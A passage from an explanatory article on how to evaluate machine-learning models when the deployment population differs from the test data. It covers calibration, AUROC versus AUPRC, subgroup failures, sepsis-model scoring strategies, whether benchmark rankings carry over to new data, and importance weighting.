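Such errors matter because a threshold reflects a judgement about harm. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer treated properly. If a woman's true risk is 11% and the model estimates 9%, her doctors will apply a stricter standard than they intended.

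Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated ADNEX by fitting a simple correction to its probabilities. The correction kept the patients in the same order, so the AUROC didn't change. Sensitivity at the 10% threshold rose, specificity fell, and accuracy got much worse. A developer who relied on accuracy would have rejected a correction that brought the probabilities closer to the observed risk.

A change in prevalence alone can ruin a model's calibration. In the worked example, a model trained on the balanced sample could correctly learn that 89% of flagged people are ill. It could then report the same 89% at the clinic, where only 14% of flagged people are ill. In *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) studied 30 medical image tasks and found that ignoring changes in prevalence can severely damage calibration, the choice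 of threshold and the estimate of performance.

Good calibration isn't enough either. A forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated, as Flores and colleagues note, but useless for deciding whom to treat. The Brier score penalises both poor ranking and poor calibration, but it also depends on how common the illness is. Giving everyone the average risk scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill but about 0.02 when 2% are, so a low Brier score for a rare disease may reflect only its rarity.

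### How an average hides a failing subgroup

The 80% sensitivity in the worked example could be an average of very different figures. Suppose 90% of the ill people in the test belong to a group in which the model catches 85% of cases, and the other 10% belong to a group in which it catches 35%. The average is 80%. At a clinic where ill patients are split evenly between the groups, sensitivity falls to 60%, although the model works as well in each group as before. If the developer had reported the two figures separately, the clinic could have predicted this drop.

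The model with the best average performance can still do worse for some groups. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis reports that MIT researchers found chest X-ray models that improved overall but did worse on patients with conditions of the lining around the lungs.

Accuracy makes a model look better than it is in subgroups where the outcome is rare, as in the Adult income data. Sensitivity, specificity and calibration in each subgroup are more informative, though they are based on fewer cases. If a test set contains 20 ill people and two of them belong to the smaller group, the model's measured sensitivity in that group depends on those two patients.

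### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall

When positive cases are rare, many researchers prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Random guessing gives an area under this curve roughly equal to the prevalence, whereas its area under the ROC curve is 0.5 at any prevalence.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, made the best-known case for this preference. They argued that ROC plots can mislead because readers take a high specificity to mean that alarms are reliable. In the worked example at 2% prevalence, raising specificity from 90% to 95% would cut false alarms from 98 to 49 and raise the positive predictive value from 14% to 25%, but it would move the point on the ROC plot by only one twentieth of the chart's width. The view is still common. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which tests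 a method on data that include card payments with a 0.17% fraud rate, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier and calls AUROC potentially misleading when the imbalance is severe.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that AUPRC is generally the better metric for rare outcomes. Let $t$ be the score of a random positive case, $\text{FPR}(t)$ the share of negative cases that score above $t$, and $P(S>t)$ the share of all cases that do. They prove that

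$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(S>t)}\right]$$

Few cases score above a high $t$, so dividing by $P(S>t)$ gives extra weight to false positives near the top of the list. Suppose a model ranks ten patients by risk, and the two who are ill come second and sixth. Moving the ill patient in second place to first raises the AUPRC from 0.42 to 0.67 (using average precision, the usual approximation). Moving the one in sixth place to fifth instead raises it only to 0.45. Either change raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.75.

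Which weighting is better depends on the use. A drug company that can afford to test only a few molecules cares about the top of the list, so McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC there. They recommend AUROC for cancer screening, because a missed case can do great harm and the cases a model misses have low scores. They also prefer AUROC for comparing models whose use isn't yet known.

McDermott and colleagues also object that AUPRC can be unfair. If an outcome is more common in one group, that group's members tend to rank highest, so improving the AUPRC mostly means improving predictions for them. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Selecting by AUROC helped both groups about equally. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where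 the groups had similar prevalences, and the bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew as the difference in prevalence increased. The theorem behind this result assumes perfect calibration in the lower-prevalence group, which real models rarely have.

McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed AUPRC is superior under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

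Others have since defended AUROC. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, used simulations and a real case to argue that its critics misinterpret how the two curves differ. Van Calster and colleagues see no reason to call AUROC misleading. They object that AUPRC ignores true negatives, the healthy people correctly classified as not needing treatment, and that it combines how well the model ranks patients with how common the condition is.

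The two sides are partly answering different questions. McDermott and colleagues are persuasive about choosing between models, where the weight given to each mistake matters more than whether the score looks high. Supporters of precision-recall are right that someone using a model for a rare disease needs to know about false alarms, which an AUROC can't show. But AUPRC doesn't show them clearly either. In RARE25, one team had the highest AUPRC on the full test set (0.82), but another team had the highest (0.53) when there were 100 normal images to one abnormal. A doctor could hardly guess from 0.53 that fewer than 4% of any team's alarms were right at 90% sensitivity.

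The positive predictive value at a stated threshold and prevalence is the probability that a flagged case is a true one, which is what the doctor needs to know. Van Calster and colleagues would still object to how RARE25 set the threshold, because requiring 90% sensitivity can imply very different views of how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one, depending on the prevalence and the specificity.

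### Three ways to score the same sepsis predictions

Metrics also depend on what researchers count as one test case. A sepsis model in intensive care typically produces a new risk score every hour, and researchers have to choose how to grade that series. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) compares three common methods. The researchers trained neural networks on US intensive care data to predict sepsis within six hours, then applied them unchanged to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin units. Sepsis occurred in 10.3% of those stays.

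| Strategy | What the researchers grade | AUROC in Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | One score per patient, from six hours before onset | 0.61 |
| Peak score | The highest score during each patient's stay | Similar to continuous |
| Continuous | Every hourly score before onset; those in the last six hours should be high | 0.67 |

Under continuous evaluation, AUROC fell from 0.84 on held-out US patients to 0.67 on the Berlin records. The difference in sepsis prevalence (5.6% in the US data) can't by itself explain the fall, because AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. Some of the fall may come from the labels. The Berlin records had no microbiology results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

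A fixed-horizon test requires knowing when sepsis will begin, which staff never know. Researchers must also choose when to grade predictions for patients who never develop sepsis. If they use the end of the stay, they grade many of these patients just before discharge, when the patients are healthiest and easiest to identify as free of sepsis. Onset matching instead gives each of these patients an artificial onset time copied from a patient with sepsis. On the US data, matching lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 and the continuous one by 0.06.

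Matching had the opposite effect on the peak score, raising its AUROC by 0.04 in the US data and 0.08 in Berlin. A longer stay gives a healthy patient more chances of a high score by accident, and matching shortens the period in which this can happen. If each hourly score had an independent 2% chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, 38% of healthy patients would cross it within one day and 77% within three.

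The choice of strategy can change which model looks better. The neural network generally beat a simple logistic regression, but in Berlin the logistic regression did better on the fixed-horizon test without matching.

Peak scores also inflate the positive predictive value. If a model raises five false alarms for a patient and a sixth just before sepsis begins, a patient-level count records one success, even though the nurse has answered six alarms and only one was useful. The researchers therefore favour continuous evaluation without matching lengths of stay, since hospitals monitor patients until they leave. That is sensible for an hourly alert, but for a system that flags each patient at most once, a peak score over a short period, with matched lengths of stay, may be closer to actual use.

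With the threshold set to 80% sensitivity, the model raised 0.25 alarms an hour for each US patient without sepsis and 0.55 for each Berlin patient without sepsis, or about 6 and 13 a day. Muting repeat alarms for four hours cut the hourly rates to 0.06 and 0.14. A Berlin ward with 20 patients without sepsis would still get about 67 false alarms a day.

### Which metrics to report together

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 metrics on two criteria. The first is that a metric should be "proper", meaning that no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to beat the right one. The second is that it should either measure purely statistical performance or correctly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen metrics met both criteria. The popular F1 score, which combines precision and recall, met neither. The researchers recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution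 of predicted probabilities for people with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs true alarms against false ones.

They regard sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as optional. These measures deserve more prominence when a buyer's population differs from the test population, provided the threshold was fixed beforehand.

| Report | What it adds |
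|---|---|
| AUROC | How well the model ranks cases, whatever the threshold |
| Calibration plot, with the ratio of observed to predicted cases | Whether users can take the probabilities at face value, and in which range they can't |
| Distribution of scores by outcome | Whether scores have shifted between datasets, and how many cases lie near the threshold |
| Sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use | How many cases the model misses and how many healthy people it flags |
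| Positive predictive value and alarms per day at the local prevalence | How often an alarm is right, and how much work the alarms create |
| The main figures for each important subgroup | Whom the average leaves out |
| Net benefit | Whether acting on the model beats treating everyone or no one |

All of these figures need confidence intervals except net benefit, where statisticians still disagree about them. The intervals are wide when the outcome is rare. Early guidance recommended at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group, which at 2% prevalence means testing 5,000 to 10,000 people. Getting equally precise figures for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population means testing ten times as many.

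## The case for trusting rankings when scores do not transfer

A buyer who is still choosing between models usually has no outcomes from the new hospital, and so cannot measure calibration or positive predictive value there. A benchmark could still help with the choice if the model that does best on it also does best at the hospital, even if the scores change. Moritz Hardt, who wrote *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that this often happens. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, he calls rankings, as opposed to evaluations, "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". His claim is about extrapolation, one of the five inferences set out earlier, but it covers only the order of the models.

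Hardt accepts most of what critics say about benchmarks: researchers game them, models exploit quirks in the data, and results often fail to carry over to real use. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable. He wants to explain why they worked anyway. According to statistical theory, test data should be locked away, but researchers put it on the internet and tuned their models against it for years, and image recognition still improved enormously. His explanation is that a competition only needs to rank the models correctly. If the winner on a benchmark tends to win elsewhere too, researchers who keep building on the winner will make real progress, even if every accuracy figure they publish is too high.

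### A second ImageNet test set

The best-known evidence comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). The researchers built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, showed them to paid online workers in grids of 48, and asked the workers to pick those that matched a class name. At least ten workers judged each photograph. The researchers then ran dozens of existing models on 10,000 of the new photographs.

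| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking barely changed. The top models that swapped places had scores so close that sampling error could explain the swaps. A straight line fit the relation well, with new accuracy equal to about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points.

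Recht and colleagues considered three reasons for the drop in scores. Chance was too small an effect to explain it, since 10,000 photographs give a margin of error of about one point. Overuse of the old test set should have affected recent models most, because their builders had the most time to tune against it, yet recent models lost slightly less than old ones. The researchers concede that this comparison would not detect overuse that had changed every model's score by the same amount. The most likely reason was that the new photographs were a little harder.

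They tested this by changing which photographs they kept. In the main version, workers had picked each photograph 73% of the time on average, close to the 71% for the original photographs, and models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test. In another version, they kept only the photographs that workers picked most often, 93% of the time on average, and models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original. Both versions came from the same pool and had correct labels. The choice of photographs moved the scores by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and similar models. In both versions, the models still fell close to a straight line when their new scores were plotted against their original ones.

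*What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2025) suggests why ImageNet scores are so sensitive to selection. ImageNet's workers looked at the pictures when choosing them, which favoured stereotypical views of each object. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on a version that Shirali and Hardt recreated by searching captions alone.

### Why a harder test can leave the order unchanged

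Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the order. Each AI model has a skill $s$, each photograph has a difficulty $\tau$, and the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If difficulty is normally distributed across a test set's photographs, with average $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy is

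$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

The probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, undoes the S-curve. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. On this scale, accuracies on an old and a new test set fall exactly on a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}}) + v, \qquad u=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2+1}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}, \qquad v=\frac{\mu_{\text{old}}-\mu_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2+1}}$$

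Since $u$ is always positive, the order of the models can't change. Suppose the new photographs are harder but equally varied, so that $u=1$ and $v=-0.4$. A model with 90% accuracy then drops to 81%, and one with 80% drops to 67%. The better model loses fewer points, as in the ImageNet results.

Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It works because it assumes each model has a single skill that applies to every photograph. A model that recognises animals well in daylight but badly at night has at least two skills, so a test set with more night photographs could change its rank.

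### Accuracy on the line

Models that are more accurate on familiar data, meaning held-out data from the population they were trained on, tend to be more accurate on shifted data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) named this finding in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple methods that copy the label of the most similar training image to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's familiar accuracy against its shifted accuracy, using the probit scale on both axes. An $R^2$ of 1 in such a plot means that all the models lie exactly on a line.

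| Familiar data | Shifted data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in ten classes | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new test set by Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated images of objects | The same objects with changed lighting and textures | 0.975 |
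| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places | 0.54 or 0.88, depending on pretraining |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise added | 0.44 |
| Tumour slides from several hospitals | Slides from another hospital | No precise line |

Making a model bigger, training it longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. A company that has tested five models on its own data could therefore fit the line and use a sixth model's benchmark score to estimate how it would do on that data.

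The tumour slides are closest to the thyroid example, and the linear trend did not hold for them. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from 95% down to about 50%, no better than guessing. Miller and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue.

They also prove that a line must appear in one simple setting. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with spread $\sigma$. In the new population the centre moves to $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

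$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{old}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

With many dimensions the right-hand side is close to zero, so all the classifiers fall near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the line can disappear. It can also disappear without an adversary if the models rely on a feature of the old population that is missing from the new one. Most of the later criticism is about this second case.

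### ImageNot, a dataset designed to be different

A rebuilt test set resembles the original, so it is a mild test of whether rankings last. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset that matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but is otherwise as different as possible. They drew the images from LAION-5B, which has 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. When choosing classes, they excluded every noun that ImageNet uses as a class and any noun with too few images. For each remaining class, they picked the images whose captions best matched the dictionary definition, as measured by a language model not trained on ImageNet. No person checked the labels, so many are wrong. A neural network correctly identified which of the two datasets an image came from 97% of the time.

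Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known designs, from AlexNet to designs of the 2020s, from scratch on the new images. Accuracy was far lower than on ImageNet, about 40% instead of 57% for AlexNet and about 60% instead of 85% for the best model. But the nine designs ranked in the same order. Their improvements relative to AlexNet also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

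Researchers who know what ranking to expect might keep adjusting a model until it reaches its expected position. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same tuning budget in advance and widened the search for good settings only if a model failed to train at all.

This is strong evidence about designs, but a buyer usually gets a finished model. Recht and colleagues tested finished models on new photographs, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt retrained each design on the new data, which let it adapt. The nine designs were also milestones, and most were well separated in accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending the result to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

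Other studies that retrained designs found a looser relation:

- In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018), the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on other tasks was 0.55 overall and 0.86 on the larger datasets.
- *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) looked at datasets that people had collected for a practical purpose. Designs newer than VGG, from 2014, brought larger gains on only two of them, one of wildlife photographs and one of human proteins.
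- *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly generated designs. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on pictures of insects, but on a dataset called Powerline they tended to do worse.

Rankings seem to carry over best between large, varied datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt suspect that ImageNet was special as a benchmark only because of its scale and diversity, which would fit the weaker results on small or specialised data. Rankings may also carry over less well among the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) corrected ImageNet's labels and found that accuracy on the old and new labels was closely related among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half.

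### When a better score goes with a worse result

A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is not what the model is supposed to recognise, such as the water behind a seabird. If the new population has different backgrounds, the models that rely most on backgrounds may score best on familiar data and worst on new data, in which case the line relating the two scores would slope downwards.

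For years, studies almost never reported such a case. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) attribute this to how those studies chose their models. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, meaning familiar and shifted data.) The researchers took ten networks already trained on the tumour slides, retrained only the last layer of each ten times, and saved a version after each of ten passes through the data, which gave them 1,000 classifiers. For nearly every network, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data moved in opposite directions during training. The pattern became obvious when they added 24,000 classifiers trained to rely on different features from one another.

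When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions from the last training pass, the downward slope vanished. These models had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy on new data, as an earlier study had reported. They also found downward slopes in four of five other datasets, including one in which models sort research abstracts by subject and are tested on abstracts from a different period.

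Some of this evidence is artificial. In one dataset, the builders deliberately reversed the link between birds and backgrounds, and the 24,000 extra classifiers came from a method that few developers use. But developers routinely pick the version of a model that scores best on familiar data. On data like the tumour slides, this could lead them to pick a version that performs worse at the new hospital.

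Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that label noise combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to turn the relation negative. For linear classifiers, it proves a lower bound on the error in the new population. Intuitively, a model can fit a mislabelled training case by giving weight to an irrelevant detail, and that weight causes errors when such details change. ImageNot's many wrong labels didn't change its ranking, but its training and test images came from the same source, so this kind of change didn't arise.

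### Whether benchmarks test for shortcuts at all

Olawale Salaudeen is first author of *ImageNot* and of two papers that question how much accuracy on the line proves. One of them, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), examines shifted datasets that researchers built to expose shortcuts. On most of these datasets, ordinary training does best, and models that are more accurate on familiar data still tend to be more accurate on the shifted data. The paper argues that this happens because the shifts leave the shortcuts working. It derives the conditions under which a shift would reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets audited in the paper still showed the line.

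If this is right, the high $R^2$ values show that rankings hold under many kinds of change, but not that they hold when a shortcut stops working. A defender of rankings could reply that the datasets reflect real changes of place and time, so perhaps shortcuts seldom break in practice. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what a dataset can reveal, not how often harmful shifts happen. The argument against rankings also risks being circular, since no dataset could count in favour of the line if researchers only accept a dataset as a proper test when the line fails on it. The audit recommends looking for events that change many things at once, such as a pandemic, which would avoid the circularity as long as researchers choose the event before seeing the results.

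### How OODSelect finds hidden reversals

Models that are more accurate on familiar data can also be more accurate on a shifted dataset as a whole, yet less accurate on part of it. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on familiar data. On 77% of the shifted images, A gets 70% right and B gets 72%. On the rest, A gets 90% and B gets 70%. Overall, A scores 74.6% and B scores 71.5%, so the ranking appears to hold, even though B is more accurate on the larger group of images.

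Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to look for such subsets. For chest X-rays, where the task is to say whether an image shows any abnormality, it works as follows:

1. Train 1,800 varied models on X-rays from four public collections, and measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from those collections.
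2. Run all the models on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, and record whether each model classified each image correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their familiar accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on those images again, using models that played no part in the search.

Trying every possible subset would take far too long. The researchers instead give each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and gradually adjust the weights to minimise

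$$\text{corr}\big(\mathbf{a}_{\text{familiar}},\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{selected}}\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The second term, with its penalty weight $\lambda$, keeps the selection close to the chosen size.

On the full set of X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, it was -0.60. This is close to the largest such subset the method can find. An appendix to the paper gives a correlation of -0.46 for the same number of images, -0.83 for 50,000 and -0.02 for 60,000.

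The researchers repeated the search on other datasets. The table uses the appendix figures and shows the largest subset they list with a linear correlation of -0.3 or lower. They also report rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models.

| Shifted data | Linear correlation, all cases | Rank correlation, all cases | Size of subset | Linear correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
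|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 0.84 | 77% | -0.46 | -0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 0.90 | 47% | -0.96 | -0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 41% | -0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.95 | 0.61 | 30% | -0.33 | -0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 27% | -0.54 | -0.28 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 0.60 | 25% | -0.40 | -0.54 |
| Sketches | 0.81 | 0.67 | 6% | -0.30 | 0.35 |

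Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, which is true for the X-rays and the comments. For the sketches and hospital 5, however, the rank correlation in the subset is positive, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative slope. The rank correlations also weaken the case for rankings. On the full sets, three of the seven are only about 0.5 to 0.6, although the linear correlations are at least 0.8. When a plot includes very bad models as well as good ones, a line can fit well even if many neighbouring models swap ranks.

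### The objection that the subsets were searched for

With tens of thousands of images to choose from, a computer can always find some on which weak models happened to beat strong ones. Salaudeen and colleagues included several controls to show that their subsets are more than luck:

- **Separate models.** They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the subset, and the remaining 20% for the final correlation. Lucky guesses by the models in the search would not recur in the others.
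- **Separate designs.** Models of the same design might share accidental habits, so in another test they kept whole families of designs out of the search. The reversal on the X-rays became weaker but remained.
- **Random subsets.** Random sets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, almost the same as the full set.
- **Hardest cases.** The 55,000 images that models most often got wrong also had a correlation of 0.84. With 5,000 images the figure was -0.40, against -0.98 for the searched subset, so difficulty may explain part of the reversal in small subsets but not in large ones.

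The subsets also make some sense to a human reader. In the wildlife data, the selected images included half-hidden animals and infrared shots, while those left out tended to show animals in the centre of the frame in daylight, like the training images. In the X-ray data, a group of conditions affecting the lining around the lungs was more common in the subset (68%) than in the full set (61%).

These controls make luck an unlikely explanation for the X-ray result, but they test it on held-out models, not held-out patients. The search used the correct answers for every image in the subset, and nobody has yet shown that it yields a rule for identifying new patients for whom the ranking will reverse. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences, so a value of -0.60 could come from models that differ by ten points on the subset or by half a point.

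The reversal may also depend on the kind of model. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text and did the task without being trained for it, kept a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness, because all the X-rays may be equally unfamiliar to such models, or these public datasets may have been in their training data.

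Results on the tumour slides depend heavily on which models researchers include. Miller and colleagues found no precise line, Teney and colleagues found a downward slope within single networks, and Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 across 944 models. A buyer usually chooses among a few serious candidates, which are likely to have similar benchmark scores. Evidence from a pool that includes much weaker models is of little help in ranking them.

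### What a ranking can and cannot decide

The evidence supports using rankings to decide which methods to pursue. A researcher who can afford to develop only two of ten ideas can reasonably choose the two that do best on a large, varied benchmark. Some choices will be wrong, but later tests can correct them, and the ImageNet record suggests that most will be right. A buyer can likewise use a ranking to draw up a shortlist.

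A ranking can't show whether the best model is good enough. For a company that needs 80% accuracy, NASNet would have passed on the original ImageNet test with 82.5% and failed on the new one with 72.2%, even though it rose from fourth place to first. A ranking alone also can't show whether a better model is worth a higher price, because that depends on how many errors it would prevent in the company's own use.

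Hardt doesn't claim that the stability of rankings in the ImageNet years extends to current language models. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, so one model may have seen more material like the test than another. To correct for this, he suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Many language benchmarks also combine a large number of tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average place on three tasks. Model B beats model A on two tasks and loses on the third, so B leads with an average place of 1.33 to A's 1.67. Two weak models then join, finishing behind both A and B on the first two tasks but between them on the third. B's average place becomes 2.0, A's stays at 1.67, and A takes the lead although neither model has changed.

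### A test that would settle the question for one use

A buyer can check whether a benchmark's ranking holds locally by running the shortlisted models on the same local cases and comparing the two rankings. This takes fewer cases than one might expect, because only the cases that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. Suppose two models each classify 1,000 local cases, and there are 60 that only model A gets right and 40 that only model B gets right. A is ahead by 2 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or 1 point, so the lead is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

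The buyer can use the same cases to judge whether either model is good enough, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points if accuracy is near 80%. To guard against hidden reversals in the ranking, the buyer should list the likely shortcuts before looking at the results and include enough cases where each shortcut would fail. For a wildlife camera that means night shots, and for a hospital it might mean scans from its oldest machine. If the models' order changes in a group of cases that will be common in use, the benchmark ranking is the wrong basis for choosing between them.

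When local outcomes don't exist yet, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial check that needs only local inputs. It measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar data and on the new data. If plotting one rate against the other across pairs gives a straight line, the models' accuracy on the two datasets tends to follow a similar line. But models that share a shortcut may agree on wrong answers, so a buyer who suspects a shortcut still needs some confirmed local outcomes.

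## The case for correcting scores to fit the deployment population

Even a reliable ranking of models doesn't show how often the best one will be wrong about a particular hospital's patients. But the hospital often knows those patients' ages, test results and other details before anyone knows their outcomes. Statisticians can use this information to correct a model's test score by giving more weight to the test cases that resemble the hospital's patients and less to the others. The corrected score estimates the model's expected error in the deployment population without using any outcomes from that population.

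Every such method must assume that something stays the same between the two populations. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) points out that if the new population can differ from the old one in any way, the problem is ill-posed, meaning the data don't determine an answer. Methods usually assume covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes, but some assume prevalence shift.

### Importance weighting

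Suppose 80% of the people in a model's test data are young and 20% are old. The model is wrong about 10% of the young and 30% of the old, so its test error is 14%. At a new site, 40% of people are young and 60% are old. If the model's error within each age group stays the same, its overall error will be 22% (0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30%).

With two groups anyone can do this sum by hand, but real records have dozens of features, and few people share all of them. Importance weighting gets the same answer by reweighting individual cases. The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 why this works. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states the result for squared errors, and it holds for other losses too:

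$$R_{\text{new}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

The expected error at the new site is the average loss in the test population after multiplying each person's loss by a weight. The weight is the share of that kind of person at the new site divided by their share in the test population. In the example, the weight is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for the young and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for the old, so the expected error is 0.8 × 10% × 0.5 + 0.2 × 30% × 3 = 22%, as before.

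Analysts usually have to estimate the weights. In *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022) pool the people from the test data and the new site, then fit a model that predicts which of the two each person came from. The odds that a person came from the new site are that person's weight. With 1,000 people from each source, the pool contains 800 young people from the test data and 400 from the new site, which gives odds of 0.5. It contains 200 old people from the test data and 600 from the new site, which gives odds of 3. With many features, predicting where someone came from is much easier than estimating how common every combination of features is.

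Weighting can't help with groups of people who are missing from the test data. If a group is rare there, its members' weights become very large and a few cases dominate the estimate. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the analyst knows them exactly. A buyer can't be sure that either assumption holds.

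One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as a way to stabilise training. Flattening the weights used for the test score makes the estimate steadier but biased. With a power of 0.5, the estimate in the example is about 17.6% instead of 22%.

### Inverse-probability weighting

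Selective labels create a separate problem. Suppose the test data cover 1,000 people, but doctors recorded outcomes for only half of the young people and a tenth of the old people. The 420 people with known outcomes are nearly all young, and the model's raw error on them is 11%.

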